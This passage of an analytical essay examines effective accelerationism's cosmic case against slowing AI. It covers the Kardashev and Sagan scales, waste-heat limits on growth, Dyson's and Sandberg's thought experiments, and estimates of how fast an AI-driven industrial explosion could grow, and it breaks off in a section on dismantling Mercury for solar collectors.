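# Cosmic expansion and the Kardashev scale in effective accelerationism's case against slowing AI

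## What effective accelerationism claims about AI and the cosmos

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is a movement that took its name in 2022. Its members believe that society should speed up technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), and that governments should leave it largely unregulated. The movement grew on Twitter among engineers, investors and anonymous accounts. Much of its output is jokes, but some of its founders argue that AI is how civilization will capture more energy, climb the Kardashev scale (a ranking of civilizations by the power they use, from planetary through stellar to galactic) and settle space. In their view, anyone who slows AI puts that future at risk.

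Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means AI that does nearly all of that work far better than the best people. A slowdown is any deliberate slowing of AI development, and a pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops some development. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

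### The founders and their texts

In May 2022 an account called Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", a line quoted in Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis). That month, four pseudonymous accounts, including Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, published a newsletter on the idea. Bayeslord stayed anonymous, but in December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI. In an interview on 29 December 2023 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon said he had seen pessimism about technology spreading online around the start of 2022. He thought such pessimism helps bring about the bad future it predicts, and he wanted an optimism that would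 spread the same way.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the reasoning behind what they called a physics-first view of the movement. They begin with the origin of life and the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter driven by an outside energy source can settle into structures shaped by its history of absorbing and dissipating energy. Jezos and bayeslord draw a much broader conclusion, that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (the part of a system's energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, evolution is a special case of this process, because things that copy themselves well use up free energy faster. Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale, since it lets an organism notice patterns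 that lead to resources, and consciousness arises once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" competing for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves energy to wherever it feeds the growth of civilization.

The authors use this to argue against regulation. They cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that, in their paraphrase, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They infer that a society adapts faster when its members try more different things. Regulators, they argue, work from crude models of a chaotic system that they can observe only in part, and a central controller is a single point of failure. Rules therefore narrow the range of experiments and slow the discovery of useful technology. Accepting or rejecting this argument does not commit anyone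 to a view on whether civilization can or should expand beyond the solar system.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which it means leaning into a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilizations that extract more free energy. It argues that civilization should expand beyond the solar system because most free energy lies there. Some in the movement, including Verdon, add that consciousness will have to move into non-biological substrates "in order to spread to the stars", and that working directly on this transfer is among the best ways to speed the growth of intelligence in the universe. The text does not mention Kardashev by name.

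Effective accelerationism openly draws on Nick Land, a British philosopher and the best-known source of earlier accelerationism. Land treats capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and that people might intensify instead of restraining. A footnote to the *Notes* credits him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The two founders kept that idea and much of the vocabulary ("technocapital" appears throughout e/acc writing) but wanted a different outcome. Land has written about a supposedly inevitable disintegration of the human species once AI becomes good enough, while Verdon talks about prosperity, larger populations and the preciousness of consciousness.

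### The quarrel with effective altruism

The name is a play on effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. One wing of EA, the longtermists, gives great weight to the far future and has put money and people into preventing an AI catastrophe. In the *Notes*, Verdon and Bayeslord contrast their hostility to heavy regulation with the "anti-AGI factions" of EA. Mother Jones described e/acc as a repudiation of the whole EA movement, which had by then lost its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, to a fraud scandal.

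Verdon says that effective accelerationism and effective altruism differ in what they measure. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that effective altruists try to maximize "hedons", units of good feeling, and that this target predictably misleads people into worrying about the pain of farmed shrimp or settling for endless pleasant scrolling. E/acc would measure civilization's progress by physical energy, which he regards as objective and hard to game. He also thinks effective altruists have gained too much power over AI companies. He gave the example of OpenAI's board, which had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman a few weeks before the podcast and then taken him back.

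Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes both effective accelerationism and longtermism, thinks the two are nearly identical. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, from December 2023, Torres points out that leading longtermists also want a civilization spread across galaxies, accept that its members might be machines, and write about the Kardashev scale. The longtermist Toby Ord proposed a fourth level for the scale, a civilization that harnesses the energy of the whole accessible universe. Torres calls the disagreement a family dispute, mostly about how dangerous AGI is and whether governments should step in. Torres has argued for years that the two belong to a single bundle of ideologies, and so has an interest in grouping them together, but the quotations support the comparison. If both sides agree that expanding into space is worthwhile, its value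 alone cannot settle whether to hurry AI development.

### What Verdon says about the Kardashev scale

Verdon refers to the scale itself in other statements. In the interview, Fridman read out a Substack post explaining e/acc, which sets four interdependent goals for civilization. The first is to increase the energy the species can harness, or "climb the Kardashev gradient", which in the short term "almost certainly means nuclear fission". The second is human flourishing through population and economic growth, and the third is the creation of AGI, "the single greatest force multiplier in human history". The fourth is interplanetary and interstellar transport. Truthdig also quotes Verdon in December 2023 as describing effective acceleration in terms of climbing the gradient.

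Verdon made his fullest statement, and the one that bears directly on slowing AI, on 29 December 2023. When Fridman raised the unintended harm that AI might do, Verdon responded by describing how much humanity could gain. He said that either people build these technologies, augment themselves and "climb up the Kardashev Scale, become multi-planetary with the aid of AI", or there is a "hard cutoff" in which they never build them and forgo the whole benefit. He also argued on moral grounds that a larger civilization can support more people, and that the present generation has to make this greater future happen "out of responsibility to those humans". Verdon was still arguing for speed some weeks later in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, an interview by Adams and Hoffman (2024).

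He rejects the charge of recklessness. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expects independent auditors to appear because customers will want proof that a product is reliable. He opposes both rules that incumbents help write and an alliance between government and the largest AI companies.

### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created one of the first web browsers, brought the case for speed to a far larger audience. On 16 October 2023 he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of more than five thousand words. Its closing list of "patron saints" includes Land and Beff Jezos. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) took listeners' questions about the essay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, and their firm reposted the conversation on 1 January 2026.

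Andreessen's objection to slowing AI concerns lives on Earth. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that a prevented AI would have prevented "a form of murder", in a passage that 404 Media reproduced. The causes of death he has in mind include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*. He also says that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He mentions other planets when discussing population, which he thinks could reach 50 billion before people settle elsewhere, but his objection to slowing AI doesn't depend on settling them.

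Critics responded immediately. A Fortune columnist (2023) doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a pause on general-purpose models would hold back medical uses too. The second is central, because Andreessen counts the deaths that a slowdown would allow, and a fair count should also include the deaths it might prevent.

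### The argument in four premises

None of the founders sets out the cosmic case as a formal argument. Put together from their texts, it runs as follows.

1. A civilization that captures more energy and spreads intelligence further is a better civilization.
2. AI is the necessary route to such a civilization, or at least the fastest one.
3. Slowing AI postpones the climb or ends it.
4. The danger from AI is small, or slowing AI would not reduce it, or what people fear would be no real loss because machine successors count too.

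Therefore people should not slow AI.

Verdon supports the first premise in two ways. Sometimes he treats energy use as the measure of progress itself. At other times he values energy because it supports more people, and he places the value in those people. These views can lead to different judgments, since a civilization that used a star's whole output to run lifeless machinery would rate very highly on the first view even though it did nothing for people. For the second premise, the founders describe AGI as a force multiplier and claim that minds must leave biology behind to travel far. Neither point shows that AI is indispensable for harnessing more energy, and the post that Fridman read out gives fission, a technology from the 1940s, as the first step.

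The fourth premise contains three separate claims, and e/acc writers move between them. Torres in Truthdig quotes Verdon as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". When Fridman asked him for a figure, however, Verdon declined, saying that civilization is too chaotic for anyone to estimate such things and that people who try are biased towards frightening futures. But "near zero" is also an estimate. If civilization is too chaotic for pessimists to forecast, that should also cast doubt on the forecast that acceleration leads to a grander future. Verdon exempts that forecast on the ground that the laws of physics favour growth.

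Verdon gives two reasons why slowing AI down would not help. He argues that buyers avoid unreliable products, so competition will select for AI that does what people want, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He also thinks a slowdown would make it more likely that a few companies and a government control AI, which is the outcome he fears most. He accepts here that something could go badly wrong, but disagrees that slowing down is the remedy.

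The claim about successors concerns values rather than probabilities. Verdon and Bayeslord write in the *Notes* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They also dismiss the worry that successors might lack consciousness, arguing that unconscious intelligence would lose out in evolution. Verdon sounded milder by the end of 2023, when he told Fridman that people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside machines that have no tie to biology. Someone who finds that future attractive may still care a great deal whether it includes humans.

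### Delay and permanent loss

The phrase "postpones or ends" in the third premise covers two very different losses. A farmer with a fifty-year lease on a wheat field loses one harvest if she starts a year late and all fifty if she never starts. The first loss is a delay cost, which is what people lose when a good thing arrives later. The second is permanent. For civilization, a permanent loss would be a cosmic future that never comes because of extinction, lasting stagnation or lasting tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his case for putting safety before speed on this difference.

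Verdon's fork in the road is between building AI and never building it, which leaves out building it later, after a pause. Fridman noticed this and asked whether there was a middle ground between the cutoff and full speed. Verdon replied that the market would supply the caution, which addresses who should be careful but not how much would be lost in a few years' delay. His "hard cutoff" fits a permanent ban, but to apply it to a pause he needs some reason to think the pause would become lasting.

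He does offer the start of an argument that a pause could cause permanent loss. He told Fridman that safety is a perfect cover for centralizing power, because people can always demand more of it, even at 99.9999 per cent, and each demand justifies more surveillance. On that account, a temporary restriction could grow into a lasting tyranny. This is a political claim that needs evidence about what happens to real restrictions, and physics has no bearing on it. The distinction between temporary and permanent loss also applies to AI itself, since an AI that killed everyone would cause a permanent loss, at least for those who do not accept its successors as heirs.

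How bad these losses are depends on whose welfare counts. On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, including the welfare of people who would otherwise never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters because of how it affects particular people, usually those who exist now or will exist anyway. The future humans to whom Verdon feels responsible will exist only if civilization grows large enough to hold them, so his appeal depends on the total view or something close to it. It also depends on a link from energy to welfare that he does not supply. Andreessen's argument works on either view, because his patients and crash victims are already alive. It also gives delay a different weight, since a cure that comes a year late sets civilization back a year but is a permanent loss for anyone who dies during that year.

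## The Kardashev scale as a measure of progress

Verdon wants civilization to climb a scale that Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, devised to help find aliens. Kardashev published it in 1964 in a five-page paper, "Transmission of information by extraterrestrial civilizations". In most of the paper, as Space.com explains in *The Kardashev scale*, he works out how powerful a signal would have to be for the radio astronomers of the time to detect it. Using the scale to judge how well a civilization is doing is a later idea that needs its own argument.

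### Kardashev's three types

Kardashev sorted civilizations by power, the rate at which they use energy. He gave his figures in ergs per second. In watts, they are:

- Type I, about 4 × 10¹² watts (four trillion): a civilization "close to the level presently attained on the earth".
- Type II, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts: a civilization that can harness the output of its own star.
- Type III, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts: a civilization with energy on the scale of its own galaxy.

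In *What Kardashev Really Said*, Nielsen (2014) reports that Kardashev's original text gave the types different roles in a radio search. Type II and III civilizations would have enough power to broadcast in every direction and still be heard, while a Type I civilization like ours would mostly listen. Power also limits how much information a sender can transmit. According to UC San Diego's *Lesson 9*, a page of astronomy teaching notes, a Type I civilization could send 140 books per second across the galaxy if it put most of its energy into the transmission.

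The astronomer Ćirković (2016), who reviewed the scale after its first half-century, admires it but describes it as a practical guide for searches, "not a profound theoretical insight into the nature of extraterrestrial intelligence". Astronomers have no idea what aliens would value or build, but anything that uses a star's worth of energy should give off a star's worth of waste heat, which astronomers can look for with telescopes. This is a good reason to rank aliens by power when planning a search, but not a reason to think that the more powerful ones live better. Kardashev did hope that the search would teach humanity about itself, and wrote in *Strategies of Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Kardashev 1980) that finding another civilization could provide a guideline to our own possible development. But he expected to learn this by studying the aliens, and did not assume that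 their energy use would reveal it.

### Sagan's formula and the moving target

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the gaps between the types were too wide to be useful, and in 1973 he proposed decimal steps between them. He set Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷ watts, and so on. As a formula, with P for power in watts:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

The logarithm log₁₀ P is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give P. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, whose logarithm is 13.3, so K = (13.3 − 6) / 10 = 0.73. A tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to the rating, and a doubling adds only 0.03. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) starts from a world energy use of 6,000 terawatt-hours in 1800, which gives a rating of about 0.58, so the whole industrial era has raised the rating by about 0.15.

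By Kardashev's own definition, people reached Type I long ago. He set the threshold at 4 × 10¹² watts, near the world's energy use when he was writing, and the world now uses about five times as much. That threshold scores only 0.66 on Sagan's formula, which puts Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, 2,500 times higher. Nielsen points out that Sagan's original wording reserved those 10¹⁶ watts "for interstellar communication", a condition that later writers dropped. The physicist Michio Kaku set the threshold higher still, at the power of all the sunlight that strikes the planet, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Popular accounts often credit these later numbers to Kardashev. For example, Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) attributes the 10¹⁶ figure to him.

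Sagan was entitled to adjust a rough scale, and Kardashev called his own estimates tentative. But Verdon praises energy as an objective measure, when only the number of watts is objective. People chose the thresholds, and nothing in particular happens to a civilization when it passes 10¹⁶ watts.

### How long the climb would take

A Type I civilization, as Sagan defined it, uses 500 times as much power as humanity does today. If energy use grows at a constant yearly rate g, reaching that level would take ln(500) / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the times for Type I and two higher targets.

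| Growth per year | Sagan's Type I (10¹⁶ W) | All sunlight reaching Earth (1.7 × 10¹⁷ W) | Sagan's Type II (10²⁶ W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 625 years | 910 years | 2,940 years |
| 2% | 314 years | 458 years | 1,480 years |
| 10% | 65 years | 95 years | 307 years |
| 30% | 24 years | 35 years | 111 years |

Balbi and Lingam say energy use grew by an average of about 2 per cent a year in the industrial era. Their totals for 1800 and 2022 imply a rate closer to 1.5 per cent, which would put Sagan's Type I more than 400 years away. The world has never sustained annual growth of 10 or 30 per cent for decades, but the table includes those rates because some accelerationists expect AI to make such growth possible.

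The arithmetic shows why accelerationists care so much about the growth rate. At 2 per cent, a five-year halt in growth would push the date back from 314 years away to 319. A permanent rise from 2 to 10 per cent would bring it forward by about 250 years. So if AI would raise growth that much, never building it would delay progress up the scale by centuries, compared with five years for building it five years late.

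### Waste heat

Growth at the Earth's surface runs into a physical limit before it gets far past Type I. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Coal and uranium release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked away, so using them adds to the Sun's warming of the surface. Switching to carbon-free nuclear power does not avoid this. The effect is tiny for now, and Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre averaged over the planet, against 2.7 from the human-caused increase in the greenhouse effect.

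They estimate the future warming from a simple balance. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it to space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its surface temperature. If T₀ is today's average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre and 238 watts per square metre is the sunlight that the planet absorbs, the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q / 238)^¼ − 1]

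Spread over Earth's surface, Sagan's 10¹⁶ watts comes to about 20 watts per square metre, which by the formula would cause nearly 6 °C of warming from waste heat alone. Balbi and Lingam set their first danger threshold at 6 °C because one modelling study found that a rapid rise of that size might collapse biodiversity worldwide. Their second threshold is about 42 °C of warming, beyond which a planet like Earth could lose its liquid water. By the same formula, that would take about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, or K = 1.09. They consider these warming figures underestimates because the formula leaves out atmospheric changes that would accompany such growth.

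"Waste Heat and Habitability" concludes that a planet loses habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth if energy use rises by about 1 per cent a year. Earlier estimates were similar or shorter. In the 1960s the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rates of his day, heat from human energy use would rival the Sun's within 200 years. In 2008 Eric Chaisson projected about 10 °C of warming over 350 years. Because the growth is exponential, large errors in the starting figures change the date only modestly.

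Balbi and Lingam also put the ceiling for any civilization confined to an Earth-like planet at K between 0.85 and 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with their temperature formula, which gives only 2 watts per square metre and about 0.6 °C of warming at K = 0.9. A ceiling slightly above K = 1 fits the rest of their paper better. Solar panels collect energy that was arriving anyway, so they add heat only by making the ground darker, but even perfect panels over the entire planet would bring a civilization no higher than K = 1.12.

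The obvious reply is to move growth off the planet, which Balbi and Lingam list as one of three possible courses, alongside extinction and an end to growth. Machinery in space can generate energy and shed heat over a far larger area. A Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors orbiting a star, would radiate its waste heat into space. Thermodynamics allows this, and waste heat gives accelerationists a reason of their own to settle space. But Balbi and Lingam warn that growth might become impractical even there, and that a civilization might overheat its planet before it manages to leave. They estimate that a chemical rocket would take around 100,000 years to reach a neighbouring star, so the extra energy use would have to stay within the solar system for roughly the first thousand years.

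The limit also matters when measuring progress by energy use. If a civilization started with fission, as e/acc recommends, and kept adding reactors on the ground until it reached Sagan's Type I, its rating would rise every year even as it badly damaged the living world. An accelerationist would rightly call that a foolish way to climb, but that judgement relies on something other than the rating.

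### Four hard cases

Verdon's more plausible reason for wanting energy is that it supports more people. On the total view, his reasoning about a civilization at a given time can be put as a product:

V = P × n × w

Here V is the total welfare at that time, P is power, n is the number of conscious lives that each watt supports, and w is the average welfare of a life. If n and w stay constant and w is positive, total welfare rises in proportion to power. The Kardashev scale measures only P, so premise 1 of the cosmic argument, that a civilization is better if it captures more energy, depends on how n and w change.

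Lifeless machinery that runs on a star's whole output rates as a full Type II, even though n is zero. An automatic beacon that turned all of a star's light into radio waves would meet Kardashev's own definition. Ćirković discusses a fictional example from the film *Forbidden Planet*, in which the Krell, a people who died out 200,000 years before the story begins, have left behind an underground machine powerful enough for at least Type I. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* answer this worry by predicting that unconscious intelligence would lose out in evolution. Even if the prediction is correct, defending the high rating this way means conceding that the energy has no value without conscious beings to enjoy it.

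It would be worse if the same star powered a trillion conscious workers whose lives were miserable, because w would then be negative and every additional watt would lower the total. A defender might reply that miserable workers are inefficient, so competition would eliminate the misery. That could be true of engineers, who can quit, but it is less convincing for beings with no bargaining power. Industrial farming shows that a rich, competitive economy can profit from keeping billions of animals in bad conditions. Anyone who thinks that Verdon's farmed shrimp feel pain will see that pain as a harm that an energy measure leaves out.

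A civilization that uses energy more efficiently could rate lower on the Kardashev scale without anyone in it being worse off. The world uses 2 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2,500 watts for each of eight billion people. At that rate, Sagan's Type I would support four trillion people. A civilization that could give people equally good lives on 250 watts each would support the same four trillion at K = 0.9 rather than 1, and it would have energy to spare if it wanted to grow.

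Ćirković takes an extreme case from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Its citizens are uploaded minds that live in virtual worlds, on hardware so small and efficient that an outside observer might detect no waste heat. They could undertake vast engineering projects but don't want to. One could try to rescue the scale by rating civilizations on the energy they could command instead of the energy they use. Egan's citizens would then rate highly, but nobody could measure that capacity directly, and a civilization would no longer need to expand to rate highly.

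Researchers have proposed other scales for similar reasons. The astrophysicist John Barrow ranked civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from building materials down through genes and atoms to space and time. Zoltán Galántai proposed ranking them by the size of disaster they could survive. His scale is closer to the concerns of people who fear an AI catastrophe, although Ćirković notes that Galántai conceded that the hardiest civilizations would also be the most widely spread, and so would probably use a great deal of energy. Centauri Dreams, discussing a paper by the NASA scientist Ravi Kopparapu, suggests that astronomers may have found no Dyson spheres because advanced societies slow their own growth.

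### Dyson's sleepers

The fourth case comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who asked in 1979 whether life could go on forever with a limited supply of energy. His answer relied on how much energy thinking requires. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. An expanding universe cools, so a being that can wait will be able to think using less energy.

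Dyson imagined a civilization that alternates between activity and hibernation. If it spends half its remaining energy each time it wakes, it uses half of the original store, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total never exceeds what it began with. If the temperature at least halves during each sleep, the smaller amount of energy supports at least as many thoughts as the last one did. The sleeps get longer and the thoughts get slower, but the civilization always wakes again, so over endless time it has infinitely many thoughts.

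The civilization's average power falls towards zero. On Sagan's formula, K becomes negative below a million watts, and it would keep falling without limit while the civilization's total experience grew without limit. If experience is what makes a civilization worth having, its rating would fall as its value rose.

Dyson assumed that the universe would go on cooling towards absolute zero. Astronomers found in the late 1990s that its expansion is accelerating, and an accelerating universe has a minimum temperature, set by faint radiation from the horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach an observer. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, give it as about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. This temperature sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of erasures, and Dyson's endless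 life is impossible if thinking requires them. Computers could avoid much of the erasure by running every step reversibly, but they would still have to erase the errors that accumulate. Dyson's case still works as a test of premise 1, because a civilization could get far more thinking out of its energy by using it slowly.

### Would it pay to wait?

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg and colleagues built on Dyson's idea to offer a possible explanation of why nobody has seen any aliens. They suggested that advanced civilizations may be "aestivating", or sleeping through a hot summer. Space is now at about 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and in the far future it will approach a minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule used then would erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now, so a civilization that cared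 about computation should gather its fuel early, store it and sleep. If that were right, a civilization using the full power of its star today would be wasting nearly all the computation that energy could eventually provide.

The economist Robin Hanson, the physicist Jess Riedel and Charles Bennett, a founder of reversible computing, rejected the argument, which Sandberg confirmed they had summarized fairly. They reply that it depends on an unstated assumption that a computer must dump its waste entropy into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of things out of balance with one another, such as hot objects near cold ones. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasure of bits and put the entropy into the cold body. The number of erasures is then limited by how much entropy the two bodies can still absorb before they reach the same temperature. One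 unit of order erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation, so the civilization gains nothing by delaying.

According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such imbalance within it. Until then, the cooling sky gives it another reason to take control of more matter. Their rebuttal removes the physical case for sleeping now, though they consider their own model crude and allow that a finite supply of background radiation might undermine both sides' conclusions.

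An accelerationist can welcome much of this. It favours acquiring resources, and it means that a civilization active now need not be giving up a huge future bonus. But it also makes the relevant quantity the stock of order a civilization can use, while the Kardashev scale measures how fast it uses energy. Two civilizations with identical stocks could do the same total amount of thinking, one in a million years and the other in a billion. The faster one would have a thousand times the power and a rating 0.3 higher. Speed has value if the stock would otherwise run down, and stars do burn whether or not anyone collects their light. That is a reason to gather and store fuel early, but a civilization could then use it more slowly.

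### Energy as a proxy for welfare

The best accelerationist reply to all these cases is that energy was only meant as a proxy. Nobody wants a star's output for its own sake, but history suggests that people with more energy live better, and energy is much easier to measure than happiness. The post that Fridman read aloud supports this reading, since it lists human flourishing and climbing the scale as separate goals. Dobruskin (2021), in *Thermodynamics approach to near future of civilization*, defends the proxy on simpler grounds, arguing that no human activity is possible without energy and that people produce energy because they want real goods and services.

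Dobruskin rejects information as an alternative measure because the Ten Commandments and a tabloid article of the same length contain about the same number of bits. His objection works just as well against energy, since printing either one takes the same amount of electricity. No accelerationist would accept his conclusion that the planet will push humanity back to a lower level of energy use and that people should agree on that level before civilization collapses. His paper argues broadly from physical principles and offers no data on how people live.

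The historical record gives the accelerationists more support. World energy use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, as population grew roughly eightfold and energy use per person rose from about 700 watts to 2,500. Over the same period, life expectancy more than doubled. Energy was not the only cause, since much of the gain came from vaccines and clean water, but pumps, fertilizer factories and hospitals all need power.

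Comparisons between countries show the same link, but it weakens as energy use rises. Robert Jackson and colleagues, in *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), compared 140 countries on nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality and happiness. Most of the measures improved steeply as energy use rose from very low levels, then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person per year. The top of that range is about 2,400 watts per person, slightly less than the present world average. Americans use more than three times as much but do not live correspondingly longer or happier lives. Such comparisons cannot prove causation, and they reflect what energy can do with today's technology. A new use for energy, such as a treatment for ageing that needed enormous computing power, could make these measures improve with energy use again.

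Within the range that people have experienced, energy use is a reasonable proxy for progress, and it makes a strong case for getting more energy to poor countries. It cannot support extrapolating to Type II, because the industrial era covers only K from 0.58 to 0.73, while Type II requires five trillion times today's power, in a civilization whose members might not be human. Verdon says that energy is hard to game. Measurements of energy use are hard to falsify, but people can raise them by wasting energy, such as by running heaters with the windows open, and they will be more tempted to do so once higher energy use becomes the goal.

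An accelerationist could also answer the levelling off by pointing out that the Kardashev scale measures total energy, and a larger total could support more people even if nobody's life got any better. On the total view this is a gain if the additional people are conscious and their lives are good, though on a person-affecting view it counts for little. Giving a world population of ten billion the 2,400 watts per person at which most of Jackson's measures have levelled off would take 2.4 × 10¹³ watts, or K = 0.74.

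## AI as the route to more energy and to space

Giving ten billion people a comfortable supply of energy would barely raise humanity's Kardashev rating, so something else would have to drive the climb to Type II. Effective accelerationists think AI will do this, which is the second premise of their cosmic argument. Verdon called AGI a force multiplier but did not explain how it would have that effect. Researchers outside the movement have tried to explain it, including some who study the dangers of AI.

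In their account, AI first automates research, including research on AI itself, and then engineering and the running of industry. Robots it controls build power plants, factories and more robots, so output can double without waiting for new workers to be born and trained. Once industry outgrows the Earth, it moves into space, where machines build a Dyson swarm that powers probes to other stars.

### From software to robot factories

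Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*. First, AI directs human workers, so that an apprentice electrician, for example, can do more of an expert's work by following instructions through an earpiece. Robots then run factories without people. Finally, microscopic machines assemble materials to order, and the world's stock of physical labour might double in days or weeks. Forethought expects industrial growth to take off only after AI has sped up AI research, and to accelerate more slowly than that research. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that the pace of the first stage will depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

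Damon Binder, who investigates existential risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the case for the robot factories in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that robots lack good control, not good hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. A machine under skilled control can therefore do skilled physical work, and an AI that could do every remote job could also control the machine. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

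Binder's step from remote work to robot control is reasonable, but today's robots fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, tasks far simpler than building a power station. In August 2026 he wrote that current systems were not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

### How fast output could double

Binder estimates how quickly an automated economy could copy itself from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. These industries depend on each other, as when steelmakers need machinery that is itself made of steel. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can grow while supplying all its own inputs. With robots and computer chips in place of workers, and American production methods as of 2017, Binder finds that physical output could double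 roughly every year. Today's economy takes decades to double because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, since extra factories are useless without extra people to staff them.

Energy would lag behind at first. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. His longer series, *The AI industrial explosion*, explains why a slow sector matters. Each sector has a payback time, which is how long its equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. The essential sector with the longest payback time limits how fast the whole economy can keep growing. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every one. At two years per doubling, humanity would still reach Sagan's Type I in about 18 years, and waste heat would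 then give it a strong reason to build elsewhere. But Binder's tables describe factories on Earth, so they cannot show how fast industry would grow in orbit.

He answers several objections. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so more expensive minerals would slow growth very little. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, since workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one. If one country banned the robots, others would gain by allowing them. The last answer is the least secure, because it is a prediction about governments, which the tables don't cover.

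Binder's headline rate is also a maximum, because it assumes that the economy reinvests everything. An economy that reinvests half would double every 20 months. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables give a maximum rate, and to make a forecast from it Binder has to assume that AGI will arrive and that its owners will want growth more than consumption.

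The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Binder points out that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs for long-standing mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But a widely cited estimate by a Nobel laureate is that AI would add only about 1 per cent to US output over a decade. Binder dismisses this estimate because it in effect assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 abilities, which is a fair objection.

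US electricity generation grew by only 0.1 per cent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At 3 per cent, output takes 23 years to double, compared with four years in Binder's model. These figures don't refute his forecast, which starts from AGI. The proofs and the code don't confirm it either, because they are work done on a computer and he is predicting steel and power stations.

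### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known design for the next step is in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. If humanity could soon start to colonize other galaxies, older civilizations in millions of galaxies could already have reached ours. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build.

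They chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and made largely of metal. Machines would mine the planet, fling the material into space with electromagnetic launchers and turn it into light mirrors that orbit the Sun and focus its rays on heat engines. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre. That would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, far more than a mirror needs. They assumed that:

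- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable power;
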